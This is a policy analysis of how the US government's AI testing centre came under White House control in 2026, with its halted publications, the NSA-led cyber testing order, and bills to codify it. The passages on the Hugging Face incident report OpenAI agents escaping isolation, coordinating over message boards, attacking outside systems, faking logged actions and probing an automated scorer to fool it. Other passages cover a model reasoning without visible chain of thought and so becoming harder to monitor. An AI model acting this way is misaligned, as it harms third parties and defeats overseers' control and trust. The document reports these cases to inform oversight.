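The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after he had led the centre for four days, Transformer reported. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. This is plausible, since the White House was openly in dispute with the company that spring. Officials could also have worried about a conflict of interest, but Burns could have addressed that by staying out of tests of Anthropic's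 models.

At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The claim comes from an unnamed senior Commerce official cited by The Information, whose report CNA summarised in October. If the account is right, the White House gained some control of the centre with Lutnick's consent, about two months before Trump signed the order.

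In May the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials wanted it removed while they finished the order. There is no sign that anyone cancelled the agreements, and Microsoft had announced its own agreement, so the removal hid little. But it showed the centre's staff that they needed White House approval even to publicise routine work.

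### The instruction to stop publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter. The centre continued to test models and share its work inside government. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not confirm or deny the instruction.

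The same people described a dispute within the administration. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow companies down.

OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's power and publicly called for it to get more money and responsibility. This support is some evidence that the centre's testers are good, because a company gains little from clumsy testing. But OpenAI also had reason to prefer the centre to an intelligence agency, because the centre was a small civilian body that it knew better and that had no power to delay a release.

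Officials presented the halt as temporary, but it continued after the stated reason for it had ended. The main deadline for carrying out the order's testing provisions passed on 1 August, and the centre still wasn't publishing its research in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

At least one report came out in July despite the halt, the centre's joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Perhaps officials minded less about reports on foreign models, or didn't want to stop a partner from publishing. The centre had never published much about American models, so outsiders lost fewer reports than the word "halt" suggests, but they lost them just as the models became much better at hacking.

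### Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a testing process. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through Cairncross), Kratsios, and the commerce secretary (through NIST's director). Because the order doesn't name a chair, commentators disagree about whether the Treasury or the NSA leads.

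In the White House text, the process works like this:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
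4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The order is less clear about the third step than this list is. It tells agencies to determine the threshold and then says that the NSA's director makes "such a determination". That could mean choosing the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. The law firm Ropes & Gray and most other commentators take it to include deciding which models cross the threshold.

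The process starts only if a developer comes forward. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien, collects responses from experts at the think tank IAPS, who mostly welcomed the order but found other gaps. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help make a biological weapon might fall below the threshold. A company might also keep its most capable model for internal use, so that no release would trigger a review. IAPS wanted the NSA to consider such models too and testers to get the full 30 days, because outside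 evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in shorter periods.

President Biden's reporting duty used a public computing threshold, so a developer could work out in advance whether it applied. Under Trump's order, a developer may not know whether its model is covered until it asks the NSA. But a test of hacking ability measures the danger much more directly than a count of computing operations. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) acknowledges that efficient training or later fine-tuning can make a model more capable without taking it over a computing threshold. She suggests combining a public screening number with classified tests. Export rules for encryption and computer hardware have worked roughly this way for decades.

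The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance applies only to section 3, and section 5 does not change the powers agencies already have under other laws, a distinction that soon affected Anthropic.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In the eight weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Export controls normally restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Here they shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, according to De Mooy, and customers lost a supplier without warning. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and for two weeks OpenAI offered it only to a limited group.

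Transformer concluded that the centre had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, although it belongs to the department that restricted them. Chris Fall, who led the centre after Burns, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and the centre seems to have tested it days before it went offline. But Fall was not among the officials Politico named as shaping the White House's first response to Mythos. Those officials included Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce.

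Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with the company to restore access. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms that industry would prefer.

Transformer is probably right that the centre had little influence, but the evidence is indirect. Fall's team's results could have reached Lutnick without Fall being present. The test took place a few days before the shutdown, which is also consistent with the test having prompted it. The way the shutdown ended is better evidence for Transformer's view. If test results had determined the decisions, officials would presumably have restored access after a new test or a fix. The published account instead describes senior officials applying pressure, although the technical meetings may have produced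 an undisclosed fix.

There is less public evidence about GPT-5.6. Transformer says the centre was only peripherally involved but gives no details of who met whom or what the tests found. Officials could settle these questions by publishing a short summary of the results and the reasons for each decision, but the halt on publication makes that unlikely.

### A framework finished in private

The order's 60-day deadline fell on Saturday, 1 August. By Monday, a White House official had confirmed that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that an official also said agencies had finished on schedule. The administration therefore appears to have met its deadline, but the only evidence available to outsiders is officials' statements.

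The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework private, although it is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Reports differ on how much of the framework the companies had seen. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor reported that those three and Meta hadn't seen the details shortly before a White House briefing. Both could be accurate if the draft was incomplete or changed later. Semafor expected the framework to resemble existing evaluations, so it may have changed little for companies that already had agreements. A company that wasn't at the briefing would have to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

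The order doesn't specify when the 30 days start or what happens if testers need longer, leaving such practical questions to the framework. De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release the model when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. She also wants developers to be able to appeal. None of these rules would reveal how the NSA tests a model, so there is little security reason to keep them private.

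### What is left to NIST

NIST helps design the process, but its director isn't among those the NSA's director must consult before making a determination. A national security memorandum Trump signed on 5 June also gave the centre no visible role. The Congressional Research Service says the memorandum assigned work on protecting data centres and advanced AI to the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA.

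Even so, the centre seems to have a role in the new testing. Transformer mentioned reports in July that the centre would be "crucial" to the voluntary standards, and CNA's October summary says it has a role in the framework, but neither describes that role. The centre most likely supplies staff and tests to a process that others run. It also keeps its agreements with developers. Because the NSA's threshold covers only hacking, the centre's work on biological and chemical risks should be less affected.

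Written guidance and new testing tools kept appearing. NIST launched its testbed for AI models in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The practices for incidents with AI agents followed in October, as did the DualChem benchmark, which FedScoop linked to a partnership with the centre. The draft on measuring uplift came out in November.

The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to findings about particular models. General advice is less likely to embarrass a company, reveal a weakness or conflict with a White House decision. The halt is also easy to overlook because the centre's website still shows plenty of recent work.

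### The autumn

Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press, which gave no date or reason. The replacement was apparently Fall, whom Transformer still described as the centre's lead in July. Since the resignation, the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. Someone running an entire agency has little time for a small testing team, or for arguing with the White House on its behalf.

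In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. In November the Associated Press sent the White House specific questions about the centre. The White House didn't answer them and instead pointed to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and to his new Super Intelligence Force.

Trump had announced the Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from Commerce or NIST. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

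Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

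The two reports rely on different people and agree on the direction of the change, so a change of this kind quite likely happened. It is unclear from the reports whether the three officials formally changed jobs. An informal arrangement would be harder for Congress to examine, because there may be no document recording who gives the orders. The centre's senior staff now apparently answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, while the NSA controls the cyber threshold and Clayton's Force coordinates the government's wider AI work.

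Congress may press harder in 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. More pressure from Congress wouldn't necessarily return testing to the centre. A bill introduced by a Democrat and a Republican on 10 November would require reviews before release but have the NSA carry them out, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. By early December there was no public sign of a permanent director or of a return to regular assessments.

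### The new name

The centre became CAISSI during these changes, but the new name came separately, from Trump's September order on the term "super intelligence" (Order 14434). The day after he signed it, NIST edited its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which still carries its original publication date.

Other agencies followed the order without changing what they did. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November and said existing programmes and contracts would continue. The Marine Corps told its staff that the rules on security, privacy and purchasing would stay the same, according to The Vanguard USA. When Lutnick renamed the centre in 2025, he also gave it new tasks. The 2026 renaming came with no new tasks, and the White House could have taken the same control of the centre without changing its name from CAISI.

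### The case for the move

Hacking is the strongest reason to involve the security agencies. A detailed public report on what a new model can break into would help attackers choose targets before defenders had fixed them. The NSA also employs people who understand advanced attacks and can compare a model's methods with classified ones. Even De Mooy, who objects to the secrecy, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, as they have long done with other technologies with both civilian and military uses.

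Supporters also hope that being closer to the White House will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, though its allocation hadn't risen by November. Their argument is serious if the centre had little influence over the Mythos decision while it was inside Commerce, because good tests are not much use if the people making decisions never see the results.

UK AISI's experience suggests that closeness to power can help. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, Transformer reported. But the institute has continued to publish its results, including success rates on simulated network attacks, without giving readers instructions for carrying them out. The American government could also bring its testers closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies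 without stopping their reports.

### The case against, and a proposed check

Under the usual reading of the order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The NSA also has an interest in models that can hack, which gives it a reason not to want every weakness fixed. Because the process is secret, outsiders probably couldn't tell if this affected its decisions.

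Critics who spoke to the Associated Press worried that officials might change or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Burns's removal makes political interference more plausible, although in that case the White House apparently acted out of hostility to a company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued more broadly that treating model safety as a national security matter pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA's role may also deter foreign developers because, as Ropes & Gray points out, their governments may object if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

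The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon choose outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which work mainly for the government and can take little other work. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use.

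This would protect the tests from the developers' influence better than from the Pentagon's. The Pentagon funds these centres and also contains the NSA, so an assessor that often contradicted the NSA's director would risk its main source of income. It could still catch honest mistakes, which are common in this work. UK AISI, for example, made a configuration error in Zero Energy. The check would be stronger if the assessors also sent their findings to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified reports. However, a second assessment would take time, and the whole review may last only 30 days.

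The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to covered models. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models in early August, according to De Mooy, and the government had not published how it chose them. A hospital or water company that wants to find its weaknesses before attackers do can't tell whether it qualifies. NIST could write the criteria with its existing staff, and publishing them wouldn't reveal anything about what a model can do.

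## What is missing when public testing and standards work stops

The US centre still tests models but no longer publishes regular assessments of them. What the public loses as a result is hard to measure, because outsiders can't count the findings that stay private. NIST has also cut back the National Vulnerability Database, and in that case people could count what was lost.

### The vulnerability database

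When someone reports a software flaw, an international programme gives it an identifying number and a short description. NIST's analysts then record how severe the flaw is, what type of weakness it is, and which products it affects. Companies' security tools use this information to prioritise fixes.

In mid-February 2024 NIST almost stopped analysing new entries in the National Vulnerability Database, its public catalogue of software flaws. The agency blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in the support it received from other agencies. By mid-May it had left about 93% of the entries added since mid-February unanalysed, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck.

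Within three months, CISA began adding some of the missing information itself, and VulnCheck and other companies offered their own data. NIST hired a contractor and aimed to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but missed that target. By November it had a full team working on new entries and had dealt with the older flaws that attackers were known to be using, but thousands of others remained. In 2025 NIST had returned to its earlier pace, but the backlog still grew. In April 2026 the agency stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers already use and those in federal or critical software, and most of the old backlog has no date for analysis.

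In this case, information clearly went missing, and several organisations did the same work separately, sometimes giving the same flaw different scores. It is much harder to show that a late NIST analysis led to a break-in. The slowdown was only one cause of the backlog, since the number of reported flaws also more than doubled between 2020 and 2025.

### What the public learns about models

System cards give a rough idea of what reaches the public from each government's testers.

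| System card | Government testing it credits |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | UK AISI, on the model's behaviour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The US centre, on biological ability |
| Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | UK AISI, several vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | UK AISI, several vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI, on cyber ranges |
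| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI, on alignment and monitoring |

The entries for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable come from Transformer. The US centre's biological evaluations of GPT-5.5 appeared about two months before White House officials told the centre to stop publishing. The outside results for GPT-6 Astra came from the nonprofit SecureBio on biology and from the security company Irregular on hacking.

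UK AISI's contribution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what a government tester can add. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. UK AISI measured how much the model could do without writing any. GPT-6 Astra solved half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on problems that take a person under 4 minutes. GPT-6 Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain 93% of the time, up from 48%.

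A model with both abilities could hide more from its monitors. UK AISI did not test whether GPT-6 Astra evades them, and it warned that the maths result might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's own tests also showed that the model had become harder to monitor, so readers have two sources for an unwelcome finding about a safeguard OpenAI relies on.

Government testers can also compare models from different companies. After testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without developers training for it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Any developer's models could therefore become better at hacking, even if the developer didn't intend it.

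The American government seems to have tested GPT-6 Astra too. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through the "standard testing process" with the government, which asked for no changes. The public doesn't know what the testers found. They may have found no serious problems, or found some and accepted them, or run out of time.

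The halt has been shown to cause the missing reports. The missing credits in system cards are weaker evidence of its effects, since developers choose what to include.

UK AISI already tests the same American models, and anyone can read its results, so a second government report on each model might add little. This is the best argument against a second testing programme. In December 2025 the UK government called its testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body. But ministers in London decide what UK AISI studies, and the institute had to pause its riskiest cyber tests after its accident in July 2026. A second laboratory can also catch the first one's mistakes.

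### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working attacks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The agents escaped their isolated environment and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

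The published outside investigation came from two private nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

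The investigators also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. This corrected the usual explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the test answers, which they could already generate. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for investigating the scorer.

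OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and they agreed terms on 29 July:

| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | The agents' first message boards in May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request | How well safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how OpenAI responded |
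| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with free use worth about $400,000 | The research model behind most of the attack |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, up from a planned two | Enough time to read most of the transcripts themselves |
| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could remove |

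The investigators took no payment. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to work through the transcripts, and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

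The most serious limit was the exclusion of OpenAI's response. What the public knows about that comes mainly from OpenAI, whose own report describes several missed chances:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
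- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. They took it offline, fixed the weakness they had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day.

The second and third events happened during the period the investigators covered but fell outside the questions they could examine. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account of why staff let the tests continue. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents.

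A public investigator could have chosen its own dates and questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena records after a plane crash and publishes its findings, although it can't impose rules on airlines. A similar body for AI could have asked why the June alert didn't stop the test and compared the answer with Anthropic's incidents.

The US centre never had such powers. When it stopped publishing, the government lost, at most, a body that could have asked OpenAI to cooperate and then published an account, though OpenAI might not have agreed.

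There is also a good case for what OpenAI did. The outside report came out about six weeks after the attack, while crash investigations often take a year or more. OpenAI's researchers answered questions freely, whereas staff facing a subpoena might have said much less. The company also invited the investigators back twice when their data proved inadequate. METR and Redwood were probably better placed than a government to work out quickly why the agents behaved as they did. But a public investigator would be better for examining the company's own response, because a company shouldn't be able to decide whether outsiders do that.

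### Testing everything an agent does

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result. For example, an agent that books the right flight passes even if it sent a passport number to the wrong company along the way.

To test everything the agent did, evaluators have to agree on what counts as a mistake, which actions to record and how to check the record. Checking is hard when the record is long, and many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Automated reviewers can read that much, but Wijk and colleagues found theirs unreliable.

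Even tests that check only the result are often faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. It examined 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other tasks is probably lower, since models passed them more often. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which would raise their scores. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too and found many faulty tasks.

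Similar problems affect tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can discover security flaws, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw. It built a better grader and offered it to the benchmark's maintainer. OpenAI also retired a biology test in which models had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target. Some early versions of its models had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one correct answer.

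A bad test can also do damage. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, which is how many of them found the message board.

The faulty tasks are well documented, and so is some duplicated effort, since each developer or institute has to find and repair the faults itself. The claim that NIST would have found them sooner is conjecture. NIST never stopped working on benchmarks, and it published a draft on them in January 2026, before OpenAI's audit. Its older practice of testing on data that developers haven't seen would at least make models less likely to learn the answers in training.

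A developer has more reason to look for benchmark faults that lower its scores than for faults that raise them, while a tester with no model to sell would have equal reason to look for both. Developers are arguably still well placed to check benchmarks, because they use them constantly and can afford the work. OpenAI published its audit, so others can dispute it. It also reports some faults that raise its own scores. It warned that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one hacking benchmark might be inflated, because the model had memorised an old flaw and used it instead of the one it was given.

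### State laws that refer to NIST

Several American states have written NIST's voluntary advice into their laws. Texas gives companies a defence against some claims under its 2025 AI law if they find a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with the latest version of NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognised risk framework. Montana requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that takes account of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a recognised alternative, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado took a similar approach in its 2024 AI Act, which legislators postponed before it took effect.

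These laws would stay in force if NIST stopped updating its texts. A reference to the "latest version" would most likely mean the last one NIST published, and companies could use the alternatives. But the advice could become outdated while keeping the same legal effect. NIST finished its risk framework in January 2023, before companies widely used AI agents, so an organisation could follow it carefully and still miss the main dangers of a system it installs today.

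Changing the risk framework's text could have a quicker effect. The White House wants NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity. If NIST does so, a Montana company could consult the new version and pay less attention to those issues, even though Montana's legislators never voted on the change. A court might object to a state letting a federal agency rewrite its law, and might apply the version of the framework that existed when the state passed the law.

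In 2025, Texas legislators made NIST AI 600-1 part of a legal defence while the Arlington report on that guidance's vague risk categories remained unpublished. A Texas company may now have to persuade a court that it substantially complied with categories that skilled testers couldn't apply. There is no evidence yet that anyone has lost a case because of this, but publishing the report would have warned legislators that the categories were vague.

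### Who could do the work instead

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could see models during development and learn how a company actually makes decisions.

More time with models would help, and a public body has no advantage over a private one if both get only a few days. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. At the model's highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples included a mention of being tested. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way. UK AISI also ran short of time and couldn't finish testing how well monitors work when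 the model acts as an agent.

Under their promises, the two companies still control how long evaluators stay, what they see and what they publish. The METR and Redwood investigation shows how much these terms matter. An agreement that let evaluators choose their own questions and publish without the company's approval, except to protect security, would be far more useful than a place to work in the company's office.

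The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor who reports to the board may find problems that managers would rather ignore. But the Accord is voluntary, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

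Audit laws in Illinois and California give outside checks a legal footing that the Accord lacks, but auditors still need standards to audit against. Financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules, while AI auditors have no agreed method for judging an agent's actions and no final NIST guideline on preventing misuse. Without these, they will probably check whether a company follows its own safety policy, which is useful only if the policy is good. If the company also chooses and pays the auditor, as usually happens in finance, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. State audits would therefore make NIST's work more valuable.

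Security agencies can take over more of the testing itself, and the government's testing of GPT-6 Astra suggests that this work continues without public reports. That may be enough if the only aim is to tell the president whether a model is too dangerous to release. But classified results are no use to a hospital choosing a model, a researcher trying to improve a test or a state legislator deciding what to require.

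A combination of these substitutes could cover most of the testing. Publication is harder to replace, because the companies and the security agencies both have reasons to keep results private.

### Would more public work have prevented the incidents?

There is little evidence for the suggestion, made by some critics of the halt, that stronger public testing would have made the incidents of 2026 less likely. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an agreement to test major new models before release might not have covered it. UK AISI had far more money than the US centre and was still publishing its results, yet its agents targeted real people that same month.

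Guidelines might more plausibly have helped. Under NIST's October 2026 practices, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run restarts. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. If a rule had required them to approve the restart, someone might have asked about the board. But staff who saw no need to stop the test in June might have given the leaders the same reassurance.

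If OpenAI had also filed a near-miss report on the message boards it saw in May, as the practices call for, and the government had warned other testers, they would have had about two months to check their own systems. Some probably would have, though a warning isn't always enough, since UK AISI had its accident days after OpenAI's public disclosure.

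## Proposals to give the programmes a permanent legal basis

The Trump administration could rename the US centre, remove its director and stop its reports without asking Congress, because Congress had never passed a law about the centre. Legislators from both parties have proposed such a law. No statute covers UK AISI either, so British ministers have much the same freedom.

### What a statute can and can't do

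A statute would oblige the government to keep the body open, so a minister who wanted to close it would first have to get the law repealed. It could also fix the body's task, which a minister can otherwise change by announcement, as Peter Kyle did in 2025 when he dropped bias from UK AISI's work. A statute can require regular reports to the legislature. In the United States it can also authorise a sum of money, which the body's supporters can cite when appropriators write the budget.

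Transformer argues that codifying the US centre would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. A law does make closure slower and easier to challenge in court, but appropriators can still deny a codified agency the money it needs, and officials can still ignore the law. Congress wrote USAID, the foreign aid agency, into law in 1998, and the Trump administration still dismantled it in 2025. NIST has had a statute since 1901 but almost stopped analysing software flaws in 2024.

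### H.R. 9363

The main House bill is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026. His co-sponsors included Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the science committee. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later.

The details are in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee worked from. Commerce would have 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, a new name for the existing body. The centre would:

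- evaluate American and foreign models for risks to national and economic security
- sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, for classified or unclassified tests
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them
- compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries
- publish a definition of the AI systems it covers within 180 days

The centre already does most of this. The biggest change is that its director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Chris Fall, who led the centre in June 2026, was apparently not among the officials who shaped the first response to Mythos. Under this bill, they would have had to include him but could have ignored his advice.

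The bill does much less about the other events of 2026. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on removal, so the White House could remove another director after four days. The bill says the director "may" publish evaluations, so the halt on publication would also be legal. The centre would owe two congressional committees an annual report on its budget, goals, staffing gaps and the state of international competition, but wouldn't have to list the models it had tested. Changing "may" to "shall" for models already on the market, with an exception for dangerous details, would fix the most important of these gaps.

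Under the bill, the centre would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had shared, and no federal, state or local authority could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. Developers would probably share more as a result. But if the ban on regulatory use had applied in June, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce couldn't use anything the company had given the centre as grounds to restrict Mythos. It is unclear whether the centre's own test results would count as information from the company.

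According to its record, the House Science Committee added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of trends in AI that does AI research. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

### The $100 million amendment

The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 appropriation. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. Babin also supported an increase, but wanted to authorise the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported.

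A House rule probably explains his caution. According to Transformer, a bill can't authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the centre's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone introduced them, but the Science Committee's record shows that Obernolte offered his. The Science Committee never voted on $100 million. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount, and at a hearing in July Obernolte still said the centre really needed close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported.

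Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on staffing. The bill would let Commerce hire experts outside the normal pay scales, at up to the vice president's salary (a little under $300,000), but it allows only 15 appointments "under this subsection", which also covers the centre's ordinary employees. Read literally, the limit would leave the centre with fewer people than it has now. The drafters presumably meant it to apply only to the highly paid experts, but they should say so before the bill becomes law.

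The bill would also give the centre only a temporary legal basis. It authorises money until fiscal 2032, but its provisions on the centre expire five years after enactment. If Trump signed it in December 2026, they would lapse in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032. The centre would then depend on an executive decision again unless Congress renewed the law.

### Its chances in Congress

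H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte said it and related bills could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A bill that hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a Senate version, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026. It would establish the centre in law, expand the government's authority to hire AI experts and require NIST to develop ways of attacking and defending AI systems in tests, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

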